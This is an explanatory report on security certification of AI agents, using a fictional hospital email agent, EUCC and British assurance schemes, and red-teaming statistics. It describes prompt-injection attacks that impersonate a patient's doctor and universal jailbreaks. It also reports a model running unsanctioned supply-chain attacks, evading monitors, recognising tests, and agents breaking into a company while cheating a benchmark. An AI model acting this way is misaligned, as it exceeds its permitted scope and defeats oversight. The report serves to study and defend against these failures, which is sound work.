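The most important gap for certification is that, under the current draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager approves the facility, so a developer's claim to meet SL5 would be a first-party declaration. The task force asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which probably makes it more practical but is also a reason to have someone else check compliance.

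### Inspection and judgement

Some of these criteria leave little room for disagreement. A reviewer can check whether 180 days of logs exist, whether a company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and whether the encryption devices on a connection come from two different suppliers, as the SL5 draft requires. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for model components they share, so anyone who receives a component can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. Shielding can be measured against the SL5 draft's requirement of 100 decibels across a stated range of frequencies.

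Other criteria are harder to judge. ETSI requires companies to design AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but doesn't specify how strong the attacker is, how many attempts they get or what failure rate is acceptable. Under this wording, one reviewer could justify passing the assistant that leaks one time in twenty because most products do worse, and another could justify failing it because patients' records are at stake.

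prEN 18282 promises "objective criteria" for whether a measure is adequate. It also allows a provider to use alternative measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies them in its documentation. A reviewer then has to judge the justification.

Many criteria require both a factual check and a judgment. For example, a reviewer can list the permissions of a hospital's AI assistant in an hour and see that it can search every patient's file. Whether it needs that access depends on how the hospital uses it. An assistant that answers questions about appointments may need only the calendar. If it drafts replies about test results, it will need some access to files, and someone has to decide how much.

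An operator can meet an easily inspected criterion without achieving its purpose. ETSI's standard requires keeping logs but only recommends analysing them. An operator could therefore store a complete record of an attack for months without anyone reading it, and a reviewer using a checklist would still have to mark the logging requirement as met.

A scheme can reduce disagreement by putting numbers in the security claim. The assistant's maker might claim that if each of 1,000 hostile messages from a named collection is sent 50 times, no more than one of those messages will ever get a record out. Two laboratories that ran this test would probably get similar results, but they would still have to judge whether the collection resembles what a real attacker would send.

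## How a review runs, from the first claim to renewal

Reviews under the Common Criteria and the EUCC follow a set order. Suppose the maker of the hospital's email assistant releases version 5.0, an agent that sends messages by itself instead of drafting them for staff. The agent runs on a model rented from another company. The maker applies for a certificate under an imaginary scheme for AI agents that copies the EUCC's steps. The test results below are also fictional.

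### Drawing the boundary

The maker first decides what the reviewers will examine, which the Common Criteria call the "target of evaluation". Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, a course from the evaluation company atsec, calls this a pragmatic decision. The target has to include the security functions, and the evaluators must be able to examine everything in it, including the source code.

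A rented model makes this difficult. The maker doesn't have the weights, and a reviewer could learn little from them about how the model responds to a hostile email. It would be easier to leave the model outside the boundary and treat it as part of the product's surroundings. The security target could then include the assumption that the model ignores instructions in incoming mail. The agent would probably pass, because the review wouldn't test the attack the hospital fears most. A buyer who reads only one page of a security target should read the assumptions.

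In the example, the certification body insists that the boundary include the model, identified by name and version date. The reviewers test the model from the outside. The boundary also includes the system prompt, the permissions, the log and the software that connects the model to the mailbox and the patient records. It does not include the hospital's mail server.

The maker has reasons to keep the rest small. Persson points out that each extra platform or configuration means more testing, and that any optional feature the vendor includes has to be good enough to pass. The maker therefore applies for certification with only one of the two mail systems it supports, and leaves out the agent's calendar function. The security target has to describe these choices accurately. According to QIMA's *Mapping EUCC to Common Criteria* (2026), a guide from a testing company, a mismatch between the target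 and the product is the most common cause of delay.

### Writing down threats and claims

In Persson's outline, the security target lists the threats, the customer's security policies and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. It then sets separate objectives for the product and its surroundings, and turns the product's objectives into requirements. It must also explain why the product's measures would counter the threats.

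The threat in the example is an outsider who can send email to the hospital and register as a patient, but has no staff account. The maker makes three claims:

| Claim | Test | First result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An outsider cannot get the agent to send a patient's record to someone with no right to it | Reviewers send each of 1,000 hostile emails 50 times. No record may get out | 37 of the emails got a record out at least once |
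| 2. The agent can open only the records of the clinic whose mailbox it serves | Reviewers use the agent's login to request 500 records from other clinics | The records system refused all 500 requests |
| 3. An outsider cannot get the agent to send patients false payment details in the hospital's name | Reviewers send each of another 1,000 hostile emails 50 times. At most one email may ever succeed | One email succeeded, in two of its 50 attempts |

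To test claim 2, the reviewers bypass the model. Permissions should hold even if an attacker completely controls what the model does, so the reviewers act as if one already does.

Claim 3 departs from the Common Criteria by tolerating one successful email. The Common Criteria's vulnerability assessment is meant to confirm that evaluators find no exploitable vulnerabilities, and a single working email that a weak attacker could write would count as such a vulnerability. A scheme for AI agents could refuse to certify claims that depend on a model's behaviour, or it could accept a failure rate and print it on the certificate, as the imaginary scheme does.

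### Handing over evidence

The maker hands over its design documents, user guides, test plans and test results. Persson writes that the Common Criteria prescribe a format only for the security target, and that most of the other documents should exist anyway. Evaluators also want records, such as visitor logs and change histories, that show the maker follows its own procedures. In Persson's experience, the time and effort in an evaluation go into producing and checking this evidence.

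Some of the material reviewers need is sensitive. NCC Group's *Service Module Commercial Evaluation Facility Services* (2024), the contract terms of a British laboratory, requires clients to give the laboratory whatever access to source code the work reasonably needs. A client that can't send the code must provide facilities for examining it.

The reviewers check the security target first, because every later step depends on it. They then read the design and the guides and look at how the maker develops and delivers the product. They test the product later because they need the design documents to know what to test and the installation guide to set up the product as a customer would. In the example, they follow the guide exactly and get an agent that keeps no log, so the maker corrects the guide.

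Next, the reviewers test whether the security functions work as described and look for ways around them. For each vulnerability they find, they calculate how much effort an attack would take.

### A failed test and its repair

In most of the 37 emails that broke claim 1, the sender posed as a patient's new doctor and asked for the record, and the agent replied to whoever had written.

The maker first trains its filter to recognise the 37 emails. The reviewers reword 20 of them, and nine get through because the filter learned to recognise the original examples but not the trick behind them.

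The maker then builds a gate, an ordinary program between the agent and the mail server. If the agent opens a patient's record while handling an email, the gate lets the reply go only to the address in that patient's file or to an institution the hospital has approved. It holds any other reply until a staff member has looked at it. The reviewers register as a patient and ask for somebody else's record, but the gate compares the address with the record and holds the message. They then resend the original 1,000 emails with 300 new ones written to defeat the gate. The agent follows the hidden instructions in 41 of them, and the gate stops every resulting message.

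Claim 1 now depends on the gate, because the model is as easy to fool as before. It also depends on staff reading the held messages rather than approving them out of habit, so the maker adds this to the assumptions in the security target. The product becomes version 5.1, and the reviewers repeat the tests for claims 2 and 3 in case the repair has broken something else.

### Issuing the certificate

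The reviewers write up their work in an evaluation technical report, which the certification body checks. In the example, the body asks why all the hostile emails were in English when a fifth of the hospital's patients write in other languages. The reviewers add 200 emails in Polish and Turkish, and the agent passes.

According to QIMA, the certification body can then issue an EUCC certificate at the "substantial" level itself, but at the "high" level the national authority reviews the report first. The laboratory can't promise the result, and under NCC Group's terms payment is due when the report is complete.

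A real AI agent would have trouble getting certified at the highest levels of the EUCC. QIMA explains that certification above VAN.3, the middle grade of vulnerability analysis, is generally possible only in certain technical domains or under a protection profile that the scheme has endorsed. The current domains cover smart cards and similar secure hardware, so someone would first have to write a suitable profile for agents.

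The certificate in the example might read:

> The laboratory examined version 5.1 of the agent, with the model version of 3 August 2026 and the settings in Annex A, between 7 September and 13 November 2026. The agent met claims 1 to 3 of its security target. The laboratory considered attackers who can email the hospital and register as patients but have no staff account. In the test for claim 3, one hostile email in 1,000 succeeded. The certificate does not cover the calendar function, assumes that trained staff review every message the gate holds, and expires on 30 November 2027. A change to the model, the settings or the gate suspends every claim that depends on the changed part.

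Existing certificates can be just as specific about their scope. HITRUST's sample letter for its one-year AI security certificate, made out to an imaginary company, names one customer portal, the data centre that hosts it and two of the company's sites.

### The assessment of FIOR's AI Gateway

A recent British case shows how much a review's result depends on which claims the reviewers examine. FIOR, a company founded in 2025, sells AI Gateway, which is security software rather than an AI model. It sits between a company's AI agents and its other systems, checks which agent is acting and blocks actions the agent has no permission to take, much like the gate in the example. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that NCC Group assessed version 26.2 against 72 claims and found none unmet. FIOR announced the result on 16 November 2026, and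 its founder said the process took under six months.

FIOR had not convinced NCC Group of one claim, that people with disabilities could securely install, use and maintain the product. This matters for security because an administrator who can't read a warning on the screen may leave the product in an unsafe state.

The assessment used Principles Based Assurance, a method the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed. Its *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) starts with broad principles, such as protecting the environment where a company builds its software, and breaks each one into claims that are easy to support with evidence. One claim under that principle is that people need more than a password to get into the environment. The evidence can be documents, interviews or test results. If a product doesn't fully meet a claim, the assessor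 explains what risk this creates.

The April 2025 edition lists 70 claims, 45 of which come from a general code of practice for software companies. FIOR's 72 claims were therefore probably close to the NCSC's standard list rather than FIOR's own statements about controlling agents. The NCSC says this kind of testing doesn't assess how well a product performs its intended function, even if that function is security. FIOR's customers have good evidence that the company builds and maintains the gateway carefully and that the gateway can withstand common attacks, but they need other evidence that it stops a misbehaving agent.

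FIOR may use the label "NCSC CRTF – Cyber Resilience Assessed", but the result is not a certification. Buyers could easily miss the difference, or take "72 claims" to mean 72 kinds of attack. RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2023), a policy report written to support the new method, recommended that the NCSC keep people who specialise in communicating assurance, and FIOR's case suggests this was good advice.

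Publishing the report lets buyers compare it with the advertising. FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's enterprise. Biometric Update points out that the report records outgoing connections to a system hosted by FIOR, without specifying what data they carry. The report is dated 9 November, three days before FIOR released version 26.2, so a careful buyer would ask FIOR to confirm that NCC Group examined the build customers receive.

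### Keeping a certificate valid after a patch

Software vendors have to fix flaws after certification, and each fix changes the product that the reviewers examined. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the code that version 5.1 uses to open attachments, and the maker fixes it in version 5.1.1. The hospital should install the patch even though the certificate doesn't cover the new version, because waiting for a new review would leave it with a known flaw. A scheme therefore needs a quick way to extend the certificate to patched versions.

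According to QIMA, the EUCC requires a certificate holder to analyse the impact of any newly discovered vulnerability that affects the certified product's rating and to notify the certification body, which may suspend or revoke the certificate if the problem is serious. The holder must also apply for reassessment if a change to the product affects its security claims. QIMA says traditional Common Criteria certification imposed no such duties after the certificate was issued. An EUCC certificate lasts up to five years.

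For version 5.1.1, the maker would list its changes and the claims they could affect. The reviewers would check the list against the code, repeat the relevant tests and recommend adding the new version to the certificate. They wouldn't need to read the whole design again.

The British method saves work in a similar way. According to NCSC, once an approved laboratory has assessed a developer against the 45 general claims, the developer doesn't have to resubmit that evidence for another product assessment. A new version of FIOR's gateway needs a new assessment, but much of the old evidence may still count.

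### When the model changes silently

A supplier can change a rented model without any action by the company that built the agent. Suppose the supplier replaces the model with one that is faster and more likely to comply with requests, but keeps the same name. The hospital's agent is still version 5.1, with the same code and settings, but the certificate names the model version of 3 August, so it no longer describes what the hospital is running.

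This affects the three claims differently. Claim 2 still holds because the records system checks the agent's login, whichever model is behind it. Claim 1 should also hold, since the gate checks the address and the record regardless of why the model wrote the message. Claim 3 depended on how the old model behaved. The new model might fail on none of the 1,000 hostile emails or on 40 of them, and nobody can know how many until someone repeats the test.

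Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid and automatically lose their status when an important condition fails. In the example, a public register would show claim 3 as suspended as soon as the model changed. The hospital could then have staff approve all outgoing messages until the reviewers repeated the test.

A certificate can lapse automatically only if someone notices that the model has changed. The agent's maker may see only a version label, which the supplier controls. The maker could negotiate advance notice of changes, or rent a fixed version of the model for as long as the supplier keeps it available. It could also send the agent a few hundred hostile emails every night and check whether their success rate jumps. If the maker runs this test itself, the hospital is again relying on the maker's word, so it would be better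 for the certification body to run it with emails the maker has never seen.

Automatic suspension could also discourage improvements. If every new model puts a claim on hold, the maker has a reason to keep an old model that is easier to attack. Quick retesting would reduce this problem, at least for claims that a machine can test.

### How often to check again

Existing schemes and guidelines differ widely on when a product needs another look:

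| Scheme or guideline | When the next check is due |
|---|---|
| EUCC | Within five years, or when a change affects the security claims |
| HITRUST's AI certificate | After one or two years |
| Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for AI applications | At least once a year, and after significant changes |
| AIUC-1 | Every quarter, for the technical tests |
| The British assessment of FIOR | At each new release |

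An annual check is enough for a company's training programme or its rules on who can enter the server room, but a model that the supplier replaces every month needs checking more often, because by the second month the certificate would describe a model no customer was using. Testing everything monthly would waste reviewers' time on policies that hadn't changed.

Brundage and colleagues would check the parts that change faster more often. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, including a system's settings and how it responds to requests. For the hospital's agent, this could mean a yearly visit to the maker, a review of the gate and permissions at each release, and automated tests with hostile emails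 every night.

The nightly test would be the weakest of these checks, since it can only repeat attacks someone has already thought of. It would probably catch a new model that is much easier to fool, but it could miss one with a single new weakness.

### What counts as a material change

Any schedule triggered by changes needs a rule for which changes count. Under the EUCC, as QIMA describes it, a change counts if it affects the security claims. The Cloud Security Alliance refers to "significant changes", and Brundage and colleagues to "major changes" such as new releases. An engineer about to edit one sentence of the system prompt couldn't tell from these phrases whether to call the reviewers.

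The strictest rule would count every change as material. It is easy to apply, and it is roughly how the British assessment treats new releases of FIOR's gateway. But a company that updates its agent every day would almost never have a valid certificate, and buyers might stop caring whether it had one.

A scheme could instead list the changes that count as material, such as a new model, a new tool, wider permissions or the removal of a filter. Developers could plan around such a list, but it would include some harmless changes and miss some dangerous ones. For example, replacing the whole model doesn't affect claim 2, but deleting half a line of the system prompt might make claim 3 false. With conventional software, a reviewer can often trace which functions a change affects. Nobody can reliably do this for a change to a model or its instructions, which is the main technical reason it is hard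 to agree on a threshold.

The scheme could rerun a standard set of attacks after each change and treat the change as material if the success rate rose above a set limit. Setting the limit would still require a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and a hospital and a restaurant could reasonably choose different limits. Developers would also prefer a higher limit than their customers would, because it would mean fewer reviews.

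Small changes can also add up. Twenty edits to a system prompt may each look trivial compared with the previous version, but together they may produce an agent that behaves quite differently from the certified one. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version with the one they examined.

The most workable rule is probably the one in the example's certificate, which lists the parts each claim depends on and treats a change to any of them as material to that claim. A new model would then suspend claim 3 but not claim 2. The rule also gives developers a reason to protect important data with gates and permissions, because claims that depend on ordinary code remain valid when the model changes.

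Even this rule would miss changes outside the product. If someone publishes a new way to hide instructions in an email, version 5.1 becomes easier to attack even though its code is the same. The EUCC requires certificate holders to analyse newly discovered vulnerabilities, which covers part of this problem if the holder hears about the attack and recognises that it works on its product.

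## What testing can show about a model's behaviour

Reviewers can prove by testing that a product has a weakness, but not that it has none. If one hostile email gets a patient's record out of a hospital's AI agent, the claim that no outsider can obtain a record is false. A thousand failed emails are much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because it also covers emails nobody has written yet. At most, reviewers can estimate how common the remaining failures are likely to be, and that estimate depends on assumptions an attacker can break.

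### What a clean run allows

Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability p of failing, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely, so the highest failure rate left is the p that solves

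(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the answer is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. At that limit, ten million requests would produce 30,000 failures. The real number may be much smaller, or zero, but the reviewer can't tell from this test. To lower the limit to ten failures in ten million requests, the reviewer would need three million trials without a failure.

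In the test of claim 1, reviewers sent each of 1,000 hostile emails 50 times. As evidence about hostile email in general, n is at most 1,000, because repeating one email reveals little about how the agent handles others. It is lower if the collection contains many variations on one idea. The agent's maker might prefer to put n at 50,000, which would overstate the evidence. For any particular email, n is only 50, so an email that failed every time could still work on about 6% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who sent it a dozen times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

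Failures in a test raise the limit. In the test of claim 3, one of the 1,000 emails succeeded, so the limit is about 0.47%, even though the certificate prints "one in 1,000".

### An attacker chooses the input

The rule of three applies only if the trials resemble later use. For ordinary mail, a reviewer can approximate this by testing on 1,000 messages drawn at random from last month's inbox and assuming that next month's will be similar.

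An attacker chooses messages deliberately rather than at random. Suppose one wording in a million defeats the agent. A reviewer who tries 1,000 random wordings has a 0.1% chance of finding it. An attacker who finds it, through skill or patient searching, will send only that wording. The failure rate for this attacker's messages is then close to 100%, whatever limit the reviewer calculated.

Some tests account for an attacker's persistence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a test in which an automated attacker adjusts its approach after each answer. It gives results for different numbers of attempts, and the model passes at n attempts only if it withstands all n. These results are a better guide for a buyer than an average over single attempts.

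The system card reports that Astra withstood an average of 99.79% of prompt injection attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success at the old rate, and about 330 at the new one. This is a real improvement, but software can send 330 emails in minutes. Real attempts also aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each failure.

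OpenAI measured this itself, using the same family of automated attackers that it trains its models against, so attackers that work differently might do better. For its fixed set of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules), OpenAI had half of the prompts written by an attacker model that had supplied no training data. A certification scheme could take the same precaution, which would have shown that the hospital agent's first filter recognised only the emails it had learned from.

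### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

The best public figures on expert red-teaming come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its experts try to get past a system's safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters that check its answers. They look for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests.

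AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so none of those systems could have been certified as having no universal jailbreak. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The time the experts needed to bypass safeguards varied widely. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts bypassed the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes because they could still use a publicly known weakness. The later system took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

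This progress is uneven. Some systems released at about the same time as the best-defended ones still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The time needed to jailbreak a system also depends on the type of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI, put it at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the filters, and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls.

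A buyer can't assume that a more capable model is also better defended. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money developers spent on defences. Developers have concentrated on biological misuse, so a good result there is weak evidence that the hospital's agent can resist an attack from a stranger who writes to it.

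### Could a scheme certify effort?

If every system eventually fails, a scheme could certify how long an expert needs to make it fail. Testers can measure this effort, it distinguishes good defences from bad ones, and the Common Criteria already include it in their attack scores. Buyers would want to know whether a system takes 10 minutes or seven hours to break.

An effort figure has the same two weaknesses as those scores, however. A known attack takes little effort to repeat, as AISI's 10-minute result shows, and better tools make new attacks easier to find. For example, AISI announced in February 2026 an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

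A test on a different kind of target shows how fast the cost of an attack can fall. AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. A security company helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

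The result proves that the network had weaknesses its expert designers had not planned. But the conditions favoured the attackers, because the models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's warning that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

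Reviewers also stop when their time runs out. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with Astra before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If a team finds nothing in four days, that shows only that the team would need more than four days to find a problem, and five might be enough.

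Using several teams would help, and the logic behind the rule of three applies to teams as well as to emails. If five teams of similar skill each spend 40 hours and all fail, up to 45% of such teams might still succeed. (This figure comes from the full equation, because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials.) With 30 teams, the limit falls to about 10%. This deals with the problem of chosen inputs, because each team chooses its own, but it only covers attackers who resemble the teams.

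A certification body can therefore certify testers' effort as a dated record of what they tried. For example, it could truthfully state that two teams of three specialists each spent 40 hours in September 2026 trying to get a patient's record out of version 5.1, with unlimited trial accounts, and failed. It couldn't truthfully add that version 5.1 "resists 40 hours of expert attack", because that is a prediction about how other people with newer tools would fare.

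### The September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tests whether models take harmful actions that nobody asked for. It described one such test in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). A supply-chain attack targets software that other people build into their own products. AISI gave models difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked open-source projects outside the scope of the task.

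Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. AISI tested Astra before its public release and without the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

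The result shows that Astra could carry out these attacks in the simulation, sometimes did so without authorisation, and did so more often than Sol under the same conditions. It doesn't mean that 29.2% of customers' tasks will end in an attack, because few customers set tasks like these and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop the behaviour.

The test's set-up may also have affected the rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The rate might have been lower if the reply had been "no". Models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Help Net Security reports that AISI saw this as the main limitation of its result.

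OpenAI had run its own test of whether models stay within their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible, and it ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%, both without the safeguards used in the live product. Both results can be correct, since the tasks differed. But a certification body might have certified Astra as the safer model if it had seen only OpenAI's test, and refused if it had seen only AISI's.

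A result of 0% also means little without the number of trials. With no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%; with none in 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1%. In a larger exercise, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Socket, a company that sells software-security tools, counts 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra, which scored 0% in another test. A few days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

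AISI's test designers had the advantage of knowing what to look for, because they based the test on earlier incidents in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that a full assessment would also have to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this.

### Inputs nobody has tested

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) uses this difficulty to argue against relying on tests to approve AI at all. It holds that a safety test is informative only when a causal theory connects the test with later use. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, regulators have good reason from physics to expect the same at 30 km/h, because the forces are smaller. They can therefore learn about many crashes from a single test. Drug trials similarly rely on theories about which patient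 traits, such as body weight, affect the response.

No such theory exists for deep-learning models, which include all of today's leading AI systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers to exploit any pattern that improves the model's results, and nobody can reliably tell which patterns the model depends on. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. If all the dangerous requests in the test contain the word "help" and the safe ones don't, the toy can get a perfect score by refusing every request that contains that word. It might then answer a dangerous request phrased without it. They also cite real cases, such as a model that tended to answer "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a".

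One objection they consider is that cars and drugs are uncertain too. They reply that when a drug causes unexpected harm, scientists can correct the theory and improve the tests, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. Another objection is that a regulator could build a test from real conversations with users. They answer that developers will revise their models until they pass, leaving the models fitted to the quirks of the test.

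By the rule of three, a product that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If its maker submits 20 equally bad versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A certificate should therefore state how many versions failed before the one that passed, and reviewers should use new test material for each version.

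Stanovsky and colleagues go too far, though, when they write that one "cannot be certain about it to any extent". Random sampling doesn't need a causal theory. A reviewer who checks 1,000 randomly chosen replies from the live product learns something about next month's replies, as long as people keep using the product in much the same way. This is good evidence about accidents in ordinary use, such as invented drug doses. Their argument is much stronger for security, because an attacker looks for the inputs that the sample missed.

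Their own remedy is to regulate models by how they are used. Where a malfunction would be too serious, a person would have to actively supervise the model and take responsibility for the outcome, however well the model had scored in tests. For low-risk uses, a warning label would be enough. For the hospital, this might mean going back to an assistant that only drafts replies. They admit that supervisors can end up approving a model's output without really checking it.

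A less drastic option is to limit what the model can do, as the hospital's gate does. Reviewers then don't need to predict how the model will respond to every email, because they can predict what the gate will do with any response. This works only for harm that ordinary code can detect. A gate can check an address against a patient's file, but it can't detect dangerous medical advice in a reply to the right patient.

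There is evidence that certifying the whole system, and not only the model, finds weaknesses that a narrower review would miss. In July 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two conventional software flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. It then discovered that combining them with agent hijacking produced an attack that worked about 50% of the time. The attacker could have impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. Reviewers would have missed the software flaws if they had tested only the model, and might have dismissed them if they had tested only the software.

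Monitoring after certification would catch some failures that testing missed. It also provides a far larger sample than any laboratory could, since every use of the product becomes a trial. But the monitor has to recognise failures, and that is getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to try, and that it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. In November 2026, AISI published a case study of how one component of an evaluation can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. A scheme that accepts monitoring as a safeguard should also have the reviewers attack the monitor.

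### Where mathematical guarantees exist

A mathematical proof would avoid the problem of untested inputs, because it covers all inputs of a stated kind. Researchers can produce such proofs for small networks. A typical proof shows that no change to an input within a certain range can alter the network's decision.

Suppose, for example, that a filter takes two measurements of an email, a and b, and blocks the email if the score 2a − b is above zero. An email with a = 3 and b = 1 scores 5. If an attacker can shift each measurement by at most 1, the lowest score they can reach is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, with a = 2 and b = 2. The filter will therefore block every version of this email that the attacker can produce, including those that nobody has tried.

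In a common neural network design, each artificial neuron either passes on a signal or outputs zero. With 300 neurons, there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations of these states, far too many for a proof to check one by one. Better methods rule out most combinations without checking each, but general-purpose models have vastly more neurons. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that even proving that a language model starts every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is an NP-complete problem. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems.

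Even with faster computers, it would still be hard to state what the proof should establish. For an image, "a small change" can mean that no pixel gets much brighter or darker. Text has no equally useful measure of how small a change is. Deleting the word "not" from an instruction can reverse its meaning, while an attacker can completely rewrite a hostile email without changing what it asks for. No one knows how to express "dangerous medical advice" as a formula that a proof could use, either.

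Proofs are more practical for the ordinary code around a model. The hospital's gate, for instance, is a short program with a precise rule about who may receive a reply. The agent's maker could try to prove that the gate follows this rule for every possible email, whatever the model writes. The proof would assume that the addresses in the files are correct and that the agent can send mail only through the gate, so the reviewers would have to check both.

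## What reviewers can check about the developer

The hospital's agent runs on a model that the agent's maker rents from another company, and the reviewers have so far tested that model only from the outside. They have to examine the supplier itself to find out whether customers get the same model the reviewers tested, whether the supplier runs less protected versions on its own computers, and whether its staff follow its published security policy.

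AI systems can cause serious harm before any customer uses them. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to work inside AI companies as an evaluator, but a test just before release cannot prevent harm that has already happened during development.

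### Four kinds of abstraction error

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which auditors can be right about the part they examined and wrong about the company:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The supplier may also run research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors who examine only the best-known system can miss the riskiest one.
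- **Configuration drift.** The supplier may loosen a filter, or send some customers' requests to a different model at certain times of day. The test results then describe a set-up that those customers don't use.
- **Safe components, unsafe assembly.** Parts that are secure separately may be insecure together, as CAISI found with ChatGPT Agent. The reverse also happens, since strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.
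- **Boundary mismatch.** A company may guard its public service well and its weights badly. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Governance includes who makes decisions and who writes the documents that auditors read. If a release policy requires the security team's approval, for example, an auditor needs to know whether that team can actually delay a release.

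### Kinds of access and the four AI Assurance Levels

With black-box access, auditors send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them, including the weights. Even black-box access can go well beyond what customers get. For example, auditors who can switch off the safety filters can see how much harm the model could do if the filters failed. To examine the company, auditors need documents, records and interviews with staff.

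Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine these kinds of access. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a little internal information | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some red-teaming, a review of documents |
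| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to important systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, comparing practice with policy |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, all relevant staff and internal messages about safety and security | Continuous monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them |
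| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, and facilities at short notice | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, taking sample chips apart to look for tampering |

### Finding mistakes

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They might conclude that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They would notice dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of the safeguards, and obvious contradictions between policies and documents. They could miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, a written policy that the company doesn't follow, or a system that nobody told them about.

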